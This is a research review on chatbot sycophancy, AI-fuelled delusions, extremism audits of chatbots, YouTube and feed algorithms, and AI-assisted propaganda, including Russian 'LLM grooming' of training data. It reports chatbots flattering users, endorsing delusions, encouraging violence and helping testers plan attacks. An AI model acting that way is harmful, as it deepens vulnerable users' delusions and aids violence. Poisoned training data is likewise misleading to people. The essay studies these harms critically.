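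People flattered each other long before chatbots existed. Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot to the yes-men who surround powerful people, and to pairs of teenagers who repeatedly validate each other's worries and become more anxious. Now anyone can have a yes-man. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to give up a position too readily when a user challenges it, and that someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start again. A user who gets a sceptical answer can also rephrase the question until he gets an answer he likes, and may remember only that one.

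Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner, are even less suited to contradicting users. Products such as Replika and Nomi simulate a personality, remember earlier conversations and respond to the user's mood. A companion that keeps telling its user he is wrong doesn't give him what he came for. A study cited by Dohnány and colleagues gives this worry some experimental support. When researchers trained models to sound more empathetic, the models became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistaken beliefs.

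General-purpose chatbots are also becoming more like companions. They have gained memories and adjustable personalities, and some encourage the user to keep talking. In tests that Better Internet for Kids (2026) summarises, ChatGPT added a follow-up prompt to 99% of its responses.

It is less clear whether affection for a chatbot makes people believe it. In another study that Dohnány and colleagues discuss, people changed their answers to general knowledge questions more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and belief in its intelligence predicted the change better than belief in its consciousness. A user who treats a chatbot as an intelligent reference tool may therefore be at least as easy to mislead as one who treats it as a romantic partner. Affection might still matter by keeping people in the conversation longer.

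### AI psychosis and radicalisation

"AI psychosis" is a popular, non-clinical name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that conflicting evidence does not change. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations, disorganised speech and difficulty functioning in daily life. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* because the reports mainly describe strange beliefs.

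A chatbot may feature in a delusion without having caused it. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Each technology shaped the content of the delusions but didn't necessarily cause them. Similarly, someone who would have become ill anyway may now become ill while talking to ChatGPT.

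In both AI psychosis and radicalisation, a person grows more certain of a belief. A radicalised person usually adopts beliefs that a movement already holds, and may be mentally healthy. A person with delusions more often believes something about himself that hardly anyone else accepts, such as that he has invented faster-than-light travel or that his chatbot has become conscious and chosen him. Most such beliefs don't endanger anyone else, though they can wreck the believer's life. Psychosis and radicalisation can overlap when a delusion includes an enemy, as it did for one user who was convinced that an AI company was committing genocide against sentient machines.

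The same loop of suspicion and agreement could plausibly drive both delusions and radicalisation, but the evidence on them is very different. Researchers studying delusions have the actual conversations of people who say they were harmed, while those studying radicalisation mostly have audits in which the user was a researcher.

### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected the chatbot logs of 19 people, many of them from a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They listed 28 behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model mark every message in which one occurred. When they checked a sample of 560 messages by hand, Gemini's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

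Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots were sycophantic in most of their messages, putting the share above 70% in one place and above 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Typically, a chatbot rephrased what the user had just said, extended it a little, and added that the thought was unique and had enormous implications. About 15% of the users' messages contained delusional thinking. Roughly half of the logs featured a home-made scientific theory, and about half featured a sentient AI.

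After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or the people who talk longest may be the ones who become romantic.

The chatbots sometimes agreed with violent ideas too. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people, and the chatbots discouraged violence after only 16.7% of them. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%. In one exchange, a user wanted revenge on a company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

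The study's main limitation is that it has no comparison group. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so they can't tell whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter anyone else. If ordinary users are told just as often that their ideas will change the world, and are mostly unaffected, then the difference lies in the user. The online posts collected in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) have the same limitation. They include an account of a friend who developed spiritual delusions after long conversations, but people don't usually post about friends who talked to a chatbot and didn't change.

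Many of the same researchers then used the order of messages in the logs to test whether the chatbots influenced users' delusions or only echoed delusions the users already had. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted two statistical models to the messages. One model allowed a chatbot's delusional messages to affect what the user wrote later, and the other did not. The model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better.

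They then estimated how strong each kind of influence was and how quickly it faded. A delusional message from the user had a large and immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded by half within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, so it was the larger effect after about two turns.

The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Averaged over the logs, a chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, and half of that influence remained two and a half messages later. Its influence on the user raised the odds of the user's messages endorsing a delusion by about half.

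A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, and after a few hours that conversation contains many pages of its own agreement. A user who begins to have doubts may therefore get a reply that supports the delusion more strongly than he does. This differs from the usual picture of a chatbot that flatters the user by copying his views. Mehta and colleagues suggest that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad answer, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

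The study shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, but not that they cause them. Some of this pattern would appear simply because a conversation stayed on one subject, such as faster-than-light travel. The human raters also agreed only moderately about which messages were delusional. An experiment could settle whether one side's messages influence the other's, but it would mean trying to make people delusional.

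### Testing chatbots with extremist prompts

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, published in July 2026, is the closest equivalent for radicalisation. Two analysts held separate conversations with each of ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each kind of hate, they played three users: one who was curious or aggrieved but held no extremist views, one who already held them, and one who wanted to act on them. Each conversation had ten prompts, for a total of 1,800 responses. The analysts scored each response from 1 (rejected the harmful idea) to 5 (endorsed or facilitated harm) and counted scores of 4 and 5 as high-risk.

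Gab's chatbot Arya gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. It was most aggressive with the merely curious user. In 96.7% of its answers to him, it tried to make his views more extreme, often by adding conspiracy theories he had not mentioned. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes a conversation about migrants in which Arya told the user, "Arm your household now." Arya is a propaganda tool working as its makers intended, and most people will never use it.

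The nine mainstream chatbots gave 54 high-risk responses, or one in every 30 responses. The three companion chatbots, Nomi, Replika and Character.AI, gave 33 of these, including 22 from Nomi. Google's Gemini gave 14, and ChatGPT and Claude gave none. The high-risk responses gave users a motive to act more than the means to do so. They most often endorsed a conspiracy theory, and few openly called for violence.

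Dukić and colleagues found that the average score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. ChatGPT's score rose by 0.3, Replika's by 0.8 and Nomi's by 1.5. In one conversation, Nomi began by defending feminism and ended by promising never to defend it again. Claude's average did not rise, and it was the only chatbot that consistently de-escalated. The chatbots were also no more careful with a user who wanted to act than with one who was just curious.

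Here too, chatbots tended to repeat the type of answer they had just given. After a mainstream chatbot had validated a user's claim uncritically, it did so again on the next turn 39% of the time. This tendency can also help users, because one protective type of answer, a short refutation without detailed guidance, was followed by another of the same type 33% of the time.

Some of the rise in risk may come from the test itself. The analysts were told to press harder whenever a chatbot yielded, so the later prompts were probably tougher than the early ones. They also set up the companions to be "judgement-free" and "edgy", which likely discouraged disagreement, although a real user could choose the same settings. An average of 2.1 out of 5 is still low. The audit is good evidence that companions yield more easily than general-purpose chatbots, at least for the few products tested, but its figures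 are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

Another audit, *Killer Apps* (March 2026), produced much more alarming numbers. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN and posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. They tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). The results are based on 720 responses (The New Republic, *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*).

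The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. The headline quotes DeepSeek's farewell to a user who had asked about rifles. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, while Perplexity helped every time. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

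ChatGPT gave no high-risk answers in the Institute's audit but helped in 61% of cases in the CCDH's. The audits may have used different versions of ChatGPT, and they also asked different kinds of questions. The Institute's analysts mostly presented hateful ideas, which a chatbot can recognise and rebut. The CCDH's testers gave a motive and asked for practical information, so they mainly tested whether chatbots would provide the means to act. A chatbot can reject an ideology in one message and answer a believer's factual question in the next. The 12% figure is more relevant to the strength of a belief, because a user who mentions an attack and hears no objection may take that as approval.

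In replies reported by the Irish Examiner, OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", Google said the model tested no longer powered Gemini, and Meta said it had fixed the problem.

Audits that ask one question at a time can't detect a chatbot that gives way gradually over a long conversation. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe a benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are building to catch this. The team writes scenarios that resemble messages from someone vulnerable to radicalisation, and asks people who work with former extremists whether the scenarios are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot. Human experts and AI judges score the chatbot's side of the whole conversation, with the experts' scores as the standard. When they described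 the project, Windeler and Rice were still annotating conversations and planned to publish results later in 2026.

Unlike these audits, trials with human subjects can measure changes in belief, though usually on much milder topics. The audits also go out of date quickly. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and newer versions have not always been safer. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including support for radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, more than its predecessor did. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to extract harmful content from four popular chatbots over several turns in May and June 2026, and still found large differences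 between them.

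## Do recommendation algorithms lead people to extremism?

A chatbot can strengthen a belief by agreeing with it, but a recommendation algorithm usually writes nothing, so it can influence people only by choosing what to show them. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that this choice could be enough to radicalise people (discussed in Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). She described how YouTube led viewers from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, and from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), the idea gained support in 2019, when a journalist traced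 one user's drift into the alt-right, a white supremacist movement most active online.

Platforms want people to keep watching, so they design their recommendation algorithms to maximise engagement. According to the rabbit-hole hypothesis, if extreme videos hold attention better than moderate ones, the algorithm will show each user steadily more extreme videos, and users will come to believe what they watch.

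The hypothesis that recommendation algorithms lead people to extremism is true only if the algorithms show people more extreme material than they would have found themselves, and watching it changes what they believe. This must happen to ordinary users, not only to people who were already looking for such material. A committed white supremacist who finds another white supremacist video in YouTube's sidebar is not an example, because he is not an ordinary user and the video has not changed his mind.

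Liu and colleagues distinguish a rabbit hole from a filter bubble, in which the algorithm keeps showing people material that matches their views but does not get more extreme.

### From milder channels to the alt-right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political groups. The mildest group was the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. Next came the "alt-lite", whose members entertain white supremacist ideas but deny holding them. The most extreme was the alt-right. The researchers could not see who watched each video, so they used 72 million comments as a substitute.

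Among people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 and could be traced in 2018, about 12% went on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with roughly 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels. About 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder groups' videos.

So people did move towards the alt-right, but the comments don't show why. Someone with no alt-right comments can only stay at zero or go up, so some of this movement would appear even if people's tastes changed at random. The comparison with mainstream media helps, but those channels included *GQ* and *Glamour*, whose viewers probably differ in many ways from fans of political podcasts. Some commenters may also have been disagreeing with the videos.

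Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined the algorithm itself by collecting more than two million recommendations in 2019 and simulating a viewer who followed them at random. A simulated viewer who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations had about a 1 in 25 chance of coming across an alt-right channel. With video recommendations, the chance was about 1 in 2,000. The simulation did not account for a user's watch history, which also affects real recommendations.

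In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) studied YouTube viewing in the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, the period when critics began to accuse YouTube of radicalising people. Far-right videos grew from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time, but the number of people who mainly watched far-right news did not grow.

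About 36% of views of far-right videos came straight after another YouTube video, so a recommendation could have led to them. The figure for left-leaning news was 40%. Another 8% of views of far-right videos came from YouTube's homepage, which also shows recommendations, and 41% came from other websites.

Far-right videos did not become more common later in a viewing session, as they should have if the algorithm were leading people step by step towards extremism. A slower drift wouldn't show up in a single session, and 80% of sessions contained only one video, but the researchers also compared each month with the next. Most viewers stayed with the same kind of news, and those who switched moved from right to left more often than from left to right.

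### Did the audience already exist?

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, offer a different explanation, based on supply and demand. In a passage that Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes on his blog, they argue that an audience for white nationalist videos existed before the videos did, and had made do with milder media because nothing closer to its views was available. In their account, YouTube made video cheap to produce and distribute, so new producers appeared and the audience switched to them. They call the opposing view the "Zombie Bite" theory because it treats extremism as something a viewer catches from a video.

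Their account fits the browsing records. People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, provide more direct evidence. For the study, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the YouTube videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended to them in the second half of 2020. The researchers used other experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and extremist ones, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's.

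Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About 85% of the views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them.

Many participants had answered questions about women in a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism. The researchers' statistical model predicted that someone with the lowest score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week in 2020, and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes. The hostility therefore came before the viewing that the researchers recorded, though these people may have watched similar videos before they became hostile.

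Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The user follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel is of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The user does not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The user does not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

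Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and reached an extremist channel. Chen and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound. They also point out that YouTube hosted these channels and let their creators make money from them, so the platform helped the audience even if its algorithm rarely brought in new viewers.

The demand-side account convincingly explains who watched these videos in 2020, but it explains less well how the videos affected them. A man who vaguely resents women already belongs to the audience as Munger and Phillips define it, but he may not have an ideology, a list of enemies or a reason to act until a video supplies them. He could seek out videos that suit him and still become more extreme by watching them.

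### Letting the algorithm choose

Researchers can use automated accounts, or bots, to separate the algorithm's choices from the user's. But a new account is a poor substitute for a real user because it has no history for YouTube to base recommendations on. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that audits with such accounts probably underestimate how often the algorithm leads users from moderate to extreme channels.

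In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers gave each bot account a political viewing history and then had it follow YouTube's recommendations, which became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average recommendation went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing ones. This pattern is much closer to a filter bubble, where recommendations match the viewer's existing politics, than to a rabbit hole, where they become much more extreme.

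However, an audit like this can't tell whether the algorithm makes viewing more extreme than it would otherwise have been. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to measure that difference. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right news, and had four bots watch the first 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The others let YouTube choose, by taking the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers calculated:

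user's preference = partisanship of the user's own videos − partisanship of the algorithm's videos

On average, the result was positive for all three bots that let YouTube choose, which means the algorithm was not pulling people towards more partisan videos. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news, who would have watched more moderate videos if they had followed the recommendations. In a separate test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

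This is strong evidence against a rabbit hole on YouTube in 2021 and 2022. But the formula treats every video in a person's history as their own preference, and some may be there because YouTube recommended them, or recommended similar ones years earlier. If those recommendations changed the person's taste, the subtraction can't remove their effect.

### Do more partisan recommendations change opinions?

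Liu and colleagues tested people rather than bots, because bots have no beliefs to change. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, each participant watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For some participants, three of the four videos on each list took the same side as the one they had just watched. For the others, the lists were evenly split.

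The slanted lists changed what people watched, partly because they offered more videos from one side, but had little effect on what people thought. In one study, conservatives who saw slanted lists became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. Almost every other effect on opinion was too small to distinguish from zero.

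The remaining experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their opinions.

These sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the minimum wage is a much less extreme topic than white nationalism. Participants had probably also heard most of the arguments before. An unfamiliar conspiracy theory might change more minds because people have no ready answer to it, or fewer because it sounds absurd. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group.

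### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change people's feeds. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithm's feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, which reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. These sources were common, but the researchers did not find that they polarised people.

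*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that turning an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effects, because they could persist afterward. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could also measure what happened when the algorithm was new to someone.

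Users who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Users who switched away from the algorithm showed no comparable change.

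Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists, so they would still see those activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no political effect in Meta's experiment.

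Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and react differently to the same posts.

Either way, the experiment shows that a commercial feed can change political opinions within weeks, but not that it can produce extremists. Millions of Americans hold the opinions in question, and the changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The algorithm also had no detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

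### Feeds that rank posts by their content

Other researchers have changed affective polarisation by altering the feed themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds for a week. A language model judged whether each political post expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved such posts up or down. According to the summary in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), users who saw more of these posts became more hostile towards the other party, and users who saw fewer became less hostile.

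This is good evidence that exposure can affect hostility, even over a short period. Gauthier and colleagues may have found no such effect because they compared X's two existing feeds, while the extension targeted hostile posts.

A feed that uses a language model can rank posts by their meaning as well as by the clicks they are likely to get. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes building such judgements into the feed's objective by translating social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a score the algorithm can minimise. A company could use the same technique to promote whatever its owner prefers.

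*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time there. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, which was also among the ten. A feed that makes people dislike their opponents less may therefore do little to change the views of the small number who support violence against them.

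### Why the findings differ

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as a failure. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found seven studies of extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender. But a study can implicate the recommender by showing that extremist videos are a few clicks away, without showing that many people make those clicks or would otherwise have watched something milder.

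YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, and later claimed that people spent 50% less time watching such videos from recommendations. Most of the reassuring studies used data from after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that the people most susceptible to extremist videos may already have been radicalised by then. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are evidence against a large earlier effect, but they don't include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. About 20% of the videos were also unavailable by the time the researchers looked them up, including everything from Infowars, a conspiracy theorist's channel that YouTube had banned. The researchers had to estimate which of the missing videos were far-right.

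Findings about YouTube may not apply to other platforms. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, the journalist Harrison Dupré (November 2026) described searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi" on a new account. She opened some of the antisemitic posts in the results, but did not like or follow anything. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in her home feed. She had not been looking for hatred, but this was only one person's experience, and she did not come to believe what she saw. Meta said that a watchdog's similar report contained errors and misrepresentations.

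Companies also control much of the evidence. Meta's cooperation allowed researchers to alter real feeds, and some of its employees co-wrote the study on like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so they relied mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used. A company can also change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers.

Even the longest of these experiments on commercial feeds covers a small part of the time people spend on social media. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues. Small effects could build up over years, or fade as people return to their usual views.

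An experiment on individual users would also miss any effect the algorithm has on everyone at once. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from the ranking which posts reach an audience and adjust what they post, which gradually changes the material available to everyone. If outrage gets attention, politicians and activists will produce more of it. Someone with a chronological feed will then see angrier posts too, so comparing chronological and algorithmic feeds will understate the algorithm's influence.

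The average effect may also reveal very little about the few people who become dangerous. Suppose recommendations turn one user in 100,000 into a violent extremist, a rate invented for illustration. YouTube's 250 million American users would then include 2,500 such people, but a study of 8,883 people, the size of Liu and colleagues' four experiments combined, would probably include none.

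## Does AI make misinformation spread further?

Recommendation algorithms spread material that other people make. Some of it is misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not the people spreading them intend to deceive. Generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce. Chatbots can also repeat false claims to people who ask about the news, and one operator could use AI to run thousands of accounts that pretend to be different people. But more misinformation doesn't necessarily mean more people see it.

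### Cheaper propaganda

During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, including memes, blogs and comments from invented people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can draft that many posts quickly, translate them, and rewrite them for different audiences. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says lower costs let many more firms sell influence campaigns.

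The best evidence of how AI affects a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to choose and rewrite articles. They accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article "favors Republicans and Trump".

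Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the switch. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods to 880 Americans. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible. Something else about the operation may have changed at the same time and contributed to these results. The study did not measure how many people read the site.

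AI's main contribution was ordinary-looking news. Most of the rewritten articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or more invented stories it planted among them. One invented story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

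Propagandists don't always hide their use of AI. For an interview study also called *Generative Propaganda*, researchers spoke to influencers and political consultants in India, who often made the AI obvious to reduce their legal risk. They wanted to persuade people, which doesn't require fooling them about where a video came from.

Extremists have used AI to make images, audio and video, including deepfakes and memes, and have used chatbots to help with recruitment, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Most AI tools block requests for illegal material, so much of the output was hate speech and what Europol calls "awful but lawful" content. Europol finds that such borderline material often draws people in before they move to private channels with explicit terrorist propaganda.

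Europol documents these uses but does not measure their effect. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. Reported attacks did not surge as AI propaganda became easier to make, but the totals also depend on policing, wars and how each country defines terrorism.

### How often do chatbots repeat false claims?

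NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Much of that increase, from 18% to 35%, came from chatbots becoming more willing to answer. They declined 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). In 2024 they gave false information in response to 18% of all questions but answered only 69% of them, so about 26% of their answers were false. The rate among answers rose from 26% to 35%, well short of double. But a refusal is safer for the user than a false answer, so the near doubling across all questions still matters.

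NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so a few difficult ones could change the result considerably. Chatbots also do worse in some languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though it counted refusals as failures.

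These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers are false, because NewsGuard asks only about claims it already knows to be false. The rate also depends on how the question is worded. It was around 16% for neutral or slanted prompts, according to unpublished figures from 2022 to 2025 that NewsGuard's researchers gave to the German broadcaster DW.

It is more useful to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise have used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared six chatbots with four search engines, using 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They asked the questions in July 2026.

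The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also had fewer complete failures than the search engines, even though NPR judged the search engines leniently. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked most of the stories overall, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries were usually right, while Microsoft Bing's usually were not. Google said that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

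Some answers included a correction that a hurried reader would miss. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a real French magazine, which had never published it. The chatbot did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

### Did Russia groom the chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda. It published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, up from about 6,000 in 2024, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue research reported by Pulse-Z. Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use. Many researchers therefore think the articles are really meant to be collected as text for AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

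Grooming could work in two ways. A chatbot with web access might find a Pravda article while answering a question, but its developer can prevent this by blocking the site. The articles might also enter the text developers use to train new models. Once a model has learned from them, their influence is much harder to remove.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In March NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network 33% of the time, and said the result validated his promise.

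Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own audit, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one several times to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (about 8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the false claim.

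Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot asked why Russia invaded Ukraine finds thousands of good articles, but one asked about a named laboratory in Armenia that features only in a Pravda story may find no other source. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on broad subjects too.

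That argument works against the idea that the network has changed what chatbots generally say about the war. It works less well against a more modest kind of grooming, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. The network's articles are then the only ones on the subject until a fact-checker writes one. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that voids can be artificial. Developers and journalists can respond the same way in either case, by publishing corrections quickly and training chatbots to give less weight to claims backed by only one kind of source.

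Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots that could search the web, so their result is little evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examines Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. The archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data.

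Forty thousand pages is a tiny share of an archive with billions, and developers filter the archive before using it. To test which articles remain after filtering, DFRLab gave a Llama model from Meta the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model completed it. The model reproduced an RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but it could not reproduce articles from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles this way because they were newer than the model's training text. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true when someone asks about Ukraine.

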